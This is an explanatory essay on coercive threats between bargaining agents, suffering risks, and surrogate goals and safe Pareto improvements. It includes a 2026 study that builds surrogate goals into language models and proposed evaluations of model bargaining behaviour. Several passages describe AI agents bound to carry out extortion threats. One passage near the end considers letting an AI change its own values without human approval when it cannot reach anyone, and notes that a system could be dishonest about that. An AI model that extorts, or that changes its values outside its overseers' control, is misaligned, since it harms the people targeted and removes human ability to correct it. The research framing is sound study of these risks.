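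A rule for everyone would still protect more people than one firm's policy, since it would also cover firms that want to make threats. Blackmail law already applies to those firms whatever software they use, if someone can trace the agent to its owner. States have no common authority above them to enforce such a rule. Two of the largest military powers were among the governments that opposed binding rules in Geneva, and any of the 128 parties can object again in 2028.

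## How bad executed threats are, and the link to suffering risks

If the Danish firm and its rival had been negotiating over a shared warehouse and the talks had failed, both would have missed a gain but stayed at 0. When the advertisements run, the two together end up 12 below where they started.

The firm chose the advertisements because they would hurt, whereas a factory that pollutes a river harms people only as a by-product of making something its owner wants to sell. A larger harm can persuade a target even if the target thinks the threat is less likely to be carried out, so a threatener whose word is in doubt has a reason to choose a crueller threat.

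The firm could instead threaten to withhold something the rival would like. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay on how good the long-term future might be, considers such threats less worrying. It argues that threatening a specific harm generally gives more leverage, for the same cost to the threatener, than threatening to destroy or withhold a comparable good.

### Concessions and preparations

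The campaigns are only part of what threats cost. Suppose 100 firms make the Danish threat with bound agents, and 90 rivals leave while 10 refuse. Each firm spends 0.5 on binding its agent, and each rival spends 0.5 on lawyers and tests.

| | Firms | Rivals | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 concessions | +360 | −360 | 0 |
| 10 campaigns | −20 | −100 | −120 |
| Preparing and resisting | −50 | −50 | −100 |
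| Total | +290 | −510 | −220 |

Somebody who cares only about total wealth will worry most about the campaigns. The rivals lose over three times as much by giving in as they do from the campaigns. (The concessions cancel out only because the Danish business is worth the same to both sides.)

Companies that nobody threatens may also prepare. If another 400 rivals each spend 0.5 on protecting themselves, the total cost rises by 200, which is more than all ten campaigns cost. Leskelä similarly argues that states that cannot make enforceable agreements keep losing resources to arms races and other preparations, even if they never fight.

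Concessions can also do harm by moving resources to people with very different aims. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, the animals are safe, but Alice spends the resources on things Bob considers worthless. Forethought adds that people with the best moral views may be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of what they have to extortion even if no one carries out a threat.

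### The argument about suffering risks

Alice's threat against animals is a small version of what some researchers fear most. A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by cause. Some would be by-products of other activities, as the misery of farmed animals is a by-product of producing cheap meat. Some would arise naturally, without anyone's involvement. Others would be deliberate. Baumann includes threats in this last group, since one side in an escalating war might threaten to bring about the worst outcome it can to make the other yield. Today's factory farms do not qualify as an s-risk under his definition, which requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now.

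The argument that executed threats could cause such a catastrophe has four premises. Powerful agents with different values will bargain with each other. Threateners will aim at whatever the target most wants to prevent, which for a compassionate target includes the suffering of others. They will carry out some of these threats. And by then they may have the means to do vast harm.

States and companies with conflicting aims already bargain all the time, which is plenty of evidence for the premise about bargaining. Who will be bargaining later is less certain. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The bargainers could be AI systems or people using powerful but narrow AI tools. If one of them came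 to dominate all the others, it would have nobody left to bargain with. Clifton thinks that outcome seems safer at first, but he doubts the analysis is so simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) says that if only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other could use the prospect of terrible outcomes to extort it. Kidnappers already do this to families, and a government indifferent to its citizens would be a poor target for them. It is conjecture that anyone will do it by threatening to make minds that run on computers suffer. Such a threat would work only against a target that believes these minds can suffer and cares about them.

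People carry out some threats, as ransomware gangs do, but nobody has seen this happen with stakes anywhere near those of an s-risk. Clifton counts execution as an inefficiency, much like war, because it leaves the threatener worse off too. The premise that threats will be carried out therefore depends on one of the causes that make threats fail even when the target believes them.

The premise about vast harm is the most speculative. Clifton expects that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as bargainers become more capable. Technology has already multiplied suffering at least once. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports that meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year around 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020. But the producers were not trying to extort anyone, and even 70 billion is small by the standards of an s-risk.

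Larger numbers probably require digital minds. In *S-risks* (2017), a talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel used a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, a human mind copied into a small household device, refuses to work as a virtual butler. An operator, Matt, speeds up time for her so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If anything like this were possible, a threatener could cause enormous suffering with some computing time. Daniel says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle. DiGiovanni is more cautious and calls it philosophically controversial whether digital minds could suffer.

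Baumann describes his scenarios as informed guesses, made without comparable precedents or feedback to correct mistakes. He adds that together they may account for only a small fraction of s-risks, because the worst may be ones nobody has thought of.

### Would capable agents settle?

An executed threat leaves both sides worse off, so agents clever enough to cause an s-risk should also be able to avoid one. Clifton shows how they might do it with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries want a territory they cannot divide. Suppose it is worth 100 to each, one country would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 40 on average to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If both trusted a simulator that gave the same odds, they could let a single simulated war decide who gets the territory. That would be worth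 60 and 40 on average, because it would avoid the damage from fighting.

A simulator is less useful against extortion. The Danish rival already has its shops and has no reason to risk them on a random draw unless it believes the threat. The two sides also need to agree on the odds, which is difficult if each has secrets, and to use the simulator before either has committed to something else. DiGiovanni accepts that AIs would have an incentive to avoid a conflict they would all regret, but argues that the familiar causes of conflict between rational people would apply to rational AIs too.

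The objection applies more strongly to harms that take a long time to inflict. If a threatener needed decades to cause huge amounts of suffering, the two sides could settle at any point, as employers and strikers can during a strike. They would lose that chance if the threatener had bound itself to continue regardless of what the target offered, or if the victims were digital minds running as fast as Greta.

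### Would the cost deter the threatener?

The losses from executing a threat deter a threatener only if they are large compared with what it hopes to gain. The threatener has to spend resources to cause the harm, and Clifton adds that it may also face retaliation or legal action. The Danish firm still makes its threat, even though it loses 2 if it executes it, because it expects most rivals to leave. Ransomware gangs can publish stolen files almost for free, and harm done in software could take similarly few resources. A threatener more powerful than any court would not fear prosecution, though it might still fear retaliation from its equals.

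### Would threateners dislike cruelty?

Most people would hate to carry out a threat of this kind, and many AI systems might be reluctant too. Reluctance makes threats less profitable. Suppose the Danish managers feel every unit the rival loses as a loss of 0.3 to themselves. A concession is then worth 2.8 to them instead of 4, and a campaign is a loss of 5 instead of 2. Bound threats are then profitable only if fewer than 36% of rivals refuse, compared with 67% if the managers didn't mind the rival's losses.

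So moderate sympathy prevents some threats but not all. Daniel replies in the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk that competition for resources can lead to suffering even if everybody dislikes suffering. Matt wants Greta to run the house; he does not want her to suffer for its own sake. Sympathy would also have to be widespread among the powerful, because a single unsympathetic party can threaten the others.

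### Would targets deter threats by refusing?

A target that everyone knows will refuse may never receive a threat, but if threateners cannot recognise such a target, it suffers the harm. Refusing is even harder for a compassionate target. Unlike a Danish rival, which risks its own money by refusing, Alice's target risks harm to the animals, and Alice may guess that he will find this unbearable.

If the target would lose 4 by conceding and the equivalent of 4 million if the threat were executed, it does better to concede unless q, the probability of execution after a refusal, is below one in a million. A reputation for refusing would be extremely valuable because it could prevent the threat from being made, but outsiders will doubt that the target would refuse when it could lose so much.

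### What does the human record show?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have threatened to. Perhaps nobody carries out the worst threats. The language models in Payne's simulated crises also often threatened cities but almost never attacked them.

But 81 years without nuclear use is a short record for such a rare event. If every year carried the same independent risk, the record would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 3.7% a year. At that rate, nuclear use would be about 98% likely over the next century. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero, so it is weak evidence either way.

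Human leaders have been able to change their minds, as Kennedy did after the Soviets shot down the U-2, but a bound agent could not. People have carried out many lesser threats, including threats to kill hostages, so human restraint seems to depend on the stakes and on someone being free to back down.

### Published estimates

Nobody appears to have published a numerical probability for an s-risk caused by executed threats. In *How likely are s-risks*, a LessWrong discussion, one user asked for published estimates comparing s-risks with human extinction. The person who replied offered none, and said that researchers had reached no consensus but that many considered s-risks very unlikely. Someone answering *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, also knew of no public estimates. One reason may be that, as Forethought notes, people hesitate to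 publish research on threats because learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely.

Sources describe the likelihood of s-risks in words rather than numbers, and their judgements vary. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses in its profile *‘S-risks’* that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni similarly says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Daniel argued in a Center on Long-Term Risk talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering says only that their probability is not negligible.

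Some of this disagreement is about definitions. A future with far more people and animals could contain more suffering than all of history even if most of them lived well. Some definitions would count that as an s-risk, but most people would not consider it worse than extinction. All these judgements also cover s-risks of every kind, so the probability for executed threats alone must be lower.

Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate s-risks because they judge each scenario separately. Ten independent scenarios with a probability of 1% each give nearly a 10% chance that at least one happens. But many of the scenarios share assumptions, such as that digital minds can suffer, and a false assumption would rule out every scenario that depends on it. Combining scenarios this way also supports concern about s-risks in general more than concern about threats, because the argument about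 threats works only if all four of its premises are true. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 6%. At 10% each, the probability is one in 10,000, and nobody has measurements that would rule out either figure.

*CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, nevertheless ranks several deliberate s-risks among the largest "in expectation", meaning probability multiplied by severity. The ranking could therefore be right even if such events are very unlikely.

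### How much suffering counts

*Convergence and Compromise* uses a simple calculation to show how much the conclusion depends on moral weights. Suppose threateners use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can, and everyone else uses the remaining 99% as well as possible. If good and bad outcomes count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98% of the best possible future. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100, or slightly worse than nothing. The same formula gives the other values in this table.

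| Share of resources spent on executed threats | Bads count equally | Bads count 10 times as much | Bads count 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 89.9% |
| 1% | 98% | 89% | −1% |
| 10% | 80% | −10% | −910% |

The heavier weight need not come from an unusual moral theory. Forethought points out that some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Because most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to executed threats, it recommends trying hard to prevent them, even at some expense to other goals.

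Althaus and Gloor use *exchange rate* to mean how much happiness a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. In one of their examples, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. This is an s-risk by their definition, but there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so even someone who weighs suffering 100 times more heavily than happiness would consider that future very good. On the strictest views, which DiGiovanni also describes, no amount of happiness can make up for severe enough suffering.

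These weights affect what people should do about other dangers. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) notes that measures against one risk may increase another. For example, preventing human extinction also preserves a future in which somebody might carry out a terrible threat. For most people that is no reason to stop preventing extinction, but it could be a reason for someone with a high enough exchange rate.

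### Small probabilities and large stakes

Baumann's *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020) compares a future with about as much suffering as today with one in which an s-risk occurs. If the second future contained 1,000 times as much suffering, a 1% chance of it would add ten times today's level to the expected total, and preventing it would matter more than fixing everything that is wrong now. A one-in-a-million chance would add only a thousandth of today's level.

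A large enough catastrophe can outweigh any small probability in this way, as in Pascal's wager, which makes many people suspicious of the method. Daniel replied in the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk that worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and knowledge of the world, whereas Pascal relied on one religious tradition among many. That is a good reason to take the probability seriously, but it does not show that the probability is large enough for s-risks to outweigh everything else. Baumann himself sees a fine line between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascal's reasoning. He supports giving s-risks moderate priority and does not consider work on them orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

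Even a high probability would be a reason to act only if people today could predictably lower it. Later generations may undo what we do now, and a measure meant to prevent threats might encourage them. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who have both contributed to the case for worrying about AI conflict, address this uncertainty in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), written with Sylvester Kollin and Nicolas Macé. According to the abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the paper develops ways to set aside consequences for which we have no idea what would be best, and argues that doing so favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. The Center still says that Clifton's 2020 agenda influences its priorities. Somebody persuaded by the paper might still want to prevent executed threats because of the harm they do to companies and hostages now.

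## Surrogate goals and other ways to make executed threats harmless

Companies can reduce the harm from executed threats without stopping anybody from making them. Suppose that in April, before anyone has threatened it, the Danish rival tells its negotiating agent how to respond if another company credibly threatens to burn some of its own money. The agent must respond exactly as if that company had threatened to spend the same amount on advertisements against the rival. The rival then lets other firms inspect the agent.

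In May the firm demands that the rival leave Denmark and announces that it will burn 2 if the rival refuses. The rival's agent counts the burning as a loss of 10. It therefore concedes if q is above 0.4, as it would have with the advertisements, and the firm's prospects are unchanged.

| What happens | Firm | Rival | Rival, as its agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival concedes | +4 | −4 | −4 |
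| The rival refuses and the firm runs the advertisements | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| The rival refuses and the firm burns the money | −2 | 0 | −10 |

The two companies now lose a combined 2 instead of 12 when a threat is executed, because the rival's agent has a *surrogate goal*. This is an extra goal given to a delegate so that threats can target something its principal does not care about.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In his example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her for money, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If all goes well, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Baumann doubts that people can change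 their goals like this, though he wonders whether strong reactions to flag burning might be an example. An AI system could have such a goal from the start.

The rival still loses 4 whenever it gives in. In the earlier example of 100 threats with 90 concessions, the rivals lost 360 by conceding and 100 from the campaigns, and surrogate goals would prevent only the loss of 100. Executed threats cause a small part of the total harm in commerce, but they cause nearly all of it with the kind of threat that could lead to an s-risk.

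### The rival's own commitment problem

When the firm threatens to burn money, the rival's managers would much rather refuse, because they lose 4 by leaving Denmark and nothing if the firm burns its own money. If they can overrule their agent, they will, and a firm that expects this will go back to threatening advertisements. The rival's agent must therefore be faithful to the April instruction even though its managers now want something else. The firm's agent must be faithful in the same way for the firm's threat to be credible.

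An agent that really has the new goal may also want to get rid of it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, thought the idea failed for this reason. An agent that fears the platinum sphere has a motive to protect this new goal with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can use it to make threats. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, and that an agent using updateless decision theory doesn't need to change its goals, because it would follow a policy of taking such threats seriously.

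The surrogate goal should also not change the agent's behavior when nobody is making threats. A rival would not want its agent to spend the marketing budget on fire prevention at banks. Baumann suggests choosing a goal about something that almost never happens by itself, or one that becomes active only in response to a threat. The second option requires the agent to tell threats from ordinary bargaining, which people can't always do either, as the disputes about baselines showed.

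### Safe Pareto improvements

The surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each side better off or, like the firm here, just as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the general idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or give it up, and can raise an army or not. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both will have armies, and if both also demand the desert there will be a devastating war.

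The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will demand, but they can still agree on new instructions. These forbid both commissions to raise an army and tell them to dislike a clash without armies exactly as much as they would have disliked a war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the commissions should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, two leaders now meet in the desert and argue instead.

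Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the new one, and Π(Γ) whatever outcome the delegates would reach in Γ. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u lists the payoffs to the original players, measured by what they really care about. "Safe" means that nobody has to estimate how likely the delegates are to clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer need only two assumptions about them for the desert example. Delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

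The countries also have to make their instructions conditional on each other. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia would invade. A surrogate goal is easier to adopt because only the target has to change its delegate, although the threatener has to notice and respond.

### Honouring a conflict that never took place

In *simulated conflict*, both sides bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) names single combat as a possible historical precedent but notes important differences. In Clifton's example, two countries use a version of this method when they let a simulator decide who gets an indivisible territory.

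Simulating a conflict suits contests that produce a winner. The Danish advertisements would not settle anything, because they would cost the rival money but leave it in Denmark. If the two companies were heading for a price war that would drive one of them out of the market, they could agree on a market model, use it to simulate the war, and have the loser leave. Both would avoid the cost of the price war.

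A simulated conflict doesn't require the sides to agree on what is fair. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two parties are deciding what values to give a successor AI. One demands 50% of the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause proposing that, if the talks fail, they struggle for control without any doomsday device. The clause applies only if the other side has a similar one. They still demand 50% and 80%, so they still end up in conflict, but both survive because no one sets off the device.

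DiGiovanni calls a procedure with such a clause a *renegotiation program*. It concedes none of its original demand, unlike a program that demands less after a clash.

### Teaching language models to fear burning money

Until this year the literature on surrogate goals was entirely theoretical. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build a surrogate goal into language models. Their opening example is much like the Danish case. The real threat is to spend $100 on negative advertisements, and the surrogate threat is to burn $100.

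The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent directory company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in.

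Before the test, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that in the models' training text, someone who makes a threat, even one to bake nine very salty loaves, usually has a reason to think the listener would mind. They adjusted the prompts until the models' answers varied and the models mostly ignored pointless threats.

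They then compared four methods:

- A *simple prompt* explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples, so that it answers surrogate threats as it used to answer real ones.
- *Three-step scaffolding* is a short program that calls the model three times. The first call decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat, the second rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and the third answers the rewritten message.
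- The last method is the same scaffolding with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model that answers is not told that the threat is a surrogate. The researchers worried that a model with this information would be less inclined to give in, since no real harm could come to its user. The rival's managers are tempted to hold out for the same reason.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the models treat both kinds of threat alike. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers measured the error as the average squared difference between two probabilities of giving in, so that an error of 0.001 would mean a typical difference of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left the answers to real threats as they were, with estimated errors below zero. (A true squared error can't be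 negative, but an estimate corrected for random sampling can.)

The researchers looked for side effects using another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire.

| Method | Typical change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | 1 to 5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
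| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on scores. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

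The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old models. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, two years before they published. That model refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced answers in just 55 of the 101 scenarios. A model from late 2026 could probably do the rewriting easily, and might follow the simple prompt much better. It might also be better at recognizing that a threat to burn money harms nobody.

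The scenarios gave the target only two options, to give in or not. A real company might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also tested only the target's side, and the whole benefit depends on whether a threatener would switch from advertisements to burning money.

### Will the threatener take the bait?

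The firm will threaten the surrogate goal only if it believes that the rival's agent has one. Baumann points out that once Alice cares about the sphere, she has an incentive to hide that she does, so she does better to announce the change in her goals before making it.

Inspecting such an agent is as hard as inspecting a bound one, but here the target wants the inspection to succeed. The three-step method might help a little, because the firm's engineers could read the short program that connects the three calls, but the rival could delete that program just as easily. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies improvements based on promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards. This requires less than reading an agent in advance, and companies that deal with each other repeatedly might manage it.

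Even a small doubt that the surrogate threat will work can lead the firm to prefer the original one. Suppose again that one rival in ten refuses, so that a bound threat to advertise earns the firm 3.4 on average. If the firm thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival's agent would ignore a threat to burn money, the surrogate threat earns it only about 3.13, so it threatens to advertise instead.

The rival could make the surrogate threat more attractive by letting the firm burn less than 2 for the same effect, a possibility DiGiovanni describes. With these numbers, this helps little because the firm rarely has to burn anything. The amount burned would have to fall below 0.14 to make up for a 5% doubt. With a 6% doubt, the surrogate threat would not be attractive enough even if the firm had to burn nothing to carry it out.

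The rival can instead make its agent a little less willing to yield to real threats. If the agent refused one in 20 of the advertising threats it would otherwise have yielded to, the two kinds of threat would be equally profitable. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option and its main drawback, which is that a firm that has never heard of surrogate goals will keep making advertising threats, meet more refusals and so run more campaigns.

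The firm may also know more than its rival about how much each kind of threat would harm the firm itself, for example by damaging its reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the case where only the threatener knows this. A listed company might find it harder to explain to its shareholders why it had burned money than why it had bought advertisements. Another company might worry more about being known for smearing competitors. No single sum of money to burn would therefore make both companies indifferent between the two threats.

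Some threateners want the real harm, so a surrogate goal won't deflect them. An agent that counts its rival's losses as its own gains gets nothing from burning money instead, and neither does a firm that wants to ruin a competitor as an example to its next target. A firm that would profit from running the threatened advertisements anyway will run them regardless of the rival agent's surrogate goal.

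### Making threats too attractive

Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be *threatener-neutral*, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less profitable. If threats become less profitable, threateners may punish the target for adopting the goal, and they would direct the punishment at what the target really cares about. He therefore prefers surrogate goals, as a first step, to a policy of refusing extortion. A target could adopt the surrogate goal first and announce later that it will refuse extortion, so that any punishment for refusing would be aimed at the surrogate.

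If threats become more profitable, there will be more of them. The managers who feel each unit the rival loses as a loss of 0.3 to themselves would stop threatening to run advertisements once 36% of rivals refused. They would keep threatening to burn money until 58% refused, because burning money hurts nobody else. A surrogate goal could therefore attract threats from people who care too much about others to run a smear campaign. The law might have the same effect. Baumann notes that death threats are illegal, while creating platinum spheres is not.

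Baumann also considers a bolder version, which he calls particularly brittle, in which the agent's surrogate goal is to prevent something its principal would welcome. If the rival's agent treated a donation to a children's hospital as it treats the advertisements, executed threats would fund hospital beds. One reason to agree that this version is brittle is that a donation earns goodwill, so the threatener would often lose less by donating than by buying advertisements, which would make threats more attractive.

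More problems appear when several targets share a goal. If the advertisements would also ruin the Danish workshop, threatening to run them puts pressure on both companies, while threatening to burn money puts pressure only on the one whose agent cares about burning. The firm may then prefer to threaten the advertisements. Baumann thinks agents would need to match their surrogate goals to their real ones in a way that preserves these overlaps, and he doesn't know how they would agree on the matching.

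### Asking for more because conflict is cheap

People who know that a clash will be harmless may be less careful to avoid one. The agent that could have 40% for certain or lock in a demand for 60% did better by locking in only if the chance of a clash was below one third, because a clash left both sides with nothing. If simulated conflict leaves each side with 30% after a clash, locking in is better up to a chance of two thirds. Two agents that each put the chance at one half would then both lock in 60%, clash harmlessly, and end up with 30%, whereas without simulated conflict both would have asked for 40%.

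The improvement is still safe in the technical sense, because 30% is better than the 0% that the same demands would have brought without it. But the demands have changed, and an agent that foresees this will take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more.

DiGiovanni discusses two ways to make that precise. *Participation independence* means that an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the scheme. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but only because it expected the other side to join, and it would have demanded 50% if it had known otherwise.

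The second condition is much harder to meet because it covers everything a principal does in expectation of the scheme. If the Danish rival opens five more shops because it no longer fears advertisements, and then meets a firm that doesn't believe in its surrogate goal, the rival has more to lose by leaving and will more readily refuse to leave. DiGiovanni has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

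### When would each side agree?

A side may reject a safe Pareto improvement even though everyone gains from it. It may fear that its willingness to take part will make the other side more aggressive, whether or not the other also takes part. The two sides may also want different improvements, in which case they would face the bargaining problem again when choosing between them.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) prove in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that, under certain conditions, agents always use such improvements, through renegotiation. They also show that each agent does at least as well by choosing a program that guarantees it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent could do better without another doing worse. DiGiovanni explains that this leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded.

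In the Danish case, the efficient outcomes run from the rival staying undisturbed (0 for the firm, 0 for the rival) to the rival leaving (+4 and −4). Across that range, the firm's lowest payoff is 0 and the rival's is −4. So if the talks failed, the rival might pay 4 to a charity while the firm cancelled its campaign. Both would prefer this to the advertisements, which would leave them at −2 and −10. Neither gains by refusing to agree, because the rival would also have ended up at −4 by leaving, and the firm would also have ended up at 0 by dropping its demand.

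DiGiovanni's agenda examines the conditions behind these results:

- The agents choose their programs independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may survive without this, but he wants to check.
- Each agent believes that a counterpart who stays out will not bargain harder against those who take part. An agent can encourage this by offering the fallback only to counterparts who don't. One of the algorithms in the 2024 paper offers it to everybody, which invites exploitation, and DiGiovanni says that it needs reworking.
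- Each agent can verify what the other *would have done* in response to a different program. That asks for even more than reading the other side's instructions. A surrogate goal might avoid the difficulty, since the other side would only have to check that the agent has the goal and full authority to act on it.

Nothing that companies use in 2026 meets the last condition.

### Commitments that close the door

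A surrogate goal probably has to be adopted before the other side commits to its threat. If the Danish firm prepays in May for a campaign that only the rival's departure can cancel, a surrogate goal that the rival adopts in June is useless, because the firm can no longer replace the campaign with a bonfire. The same is true if the firm's agent already has irrevocable orders to run the advertisements and nothing else. The rival may also have trouble persuading anyone that its demands are honest if it set them first and then made conflict painless for itself.

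Sensible safety rules can have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve, a surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human, and expects it to add very little risk of misalignment. Developers may worry more about the exception, because a system could be wrong or dishonest about whether it could reach anyone.

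The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether current models would rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. DiGiovanni's agenda proposes tests for several failures. A model may endorse an irreversible commitment that leaves no room for a safe Pareto improvement, even if only because the user asked for the commitment. It may misunderstand what such an improvement is, or fail to suggest one where it would plainly help. It may also make a high-stakes decision without looking into the alternatives when it had time to do so. The Danish managers' order to run the campaign and ignore all later instructions would make a good test case. A model would presumably fail if it wrote up the order without mentioning that the order left no alternative to the advertisements.

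*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for these tests and gives DiGiovanni's rough sense of which answers are unambiguously bad. He wants to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. He expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how much can be learned about later models from today's. In his experience, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks.

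The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the Center has posted a first brief account of the tests and is building a benchmark of how well models understand the subject. The Center also says a shortage of people is holding the work back, and it announced a four-week online course in August to train more. DiGiovanni has since drawn up plans for 2027, which the Center may still change in response to expert comments.

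DiGiovanni agrees with sceptics that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting. He still argues for working on these improvements now, because the stakes are so high that the chance of systems not using them matters, and because a hasty commitment by an earlier system or its owners could prevent a later system from using them.
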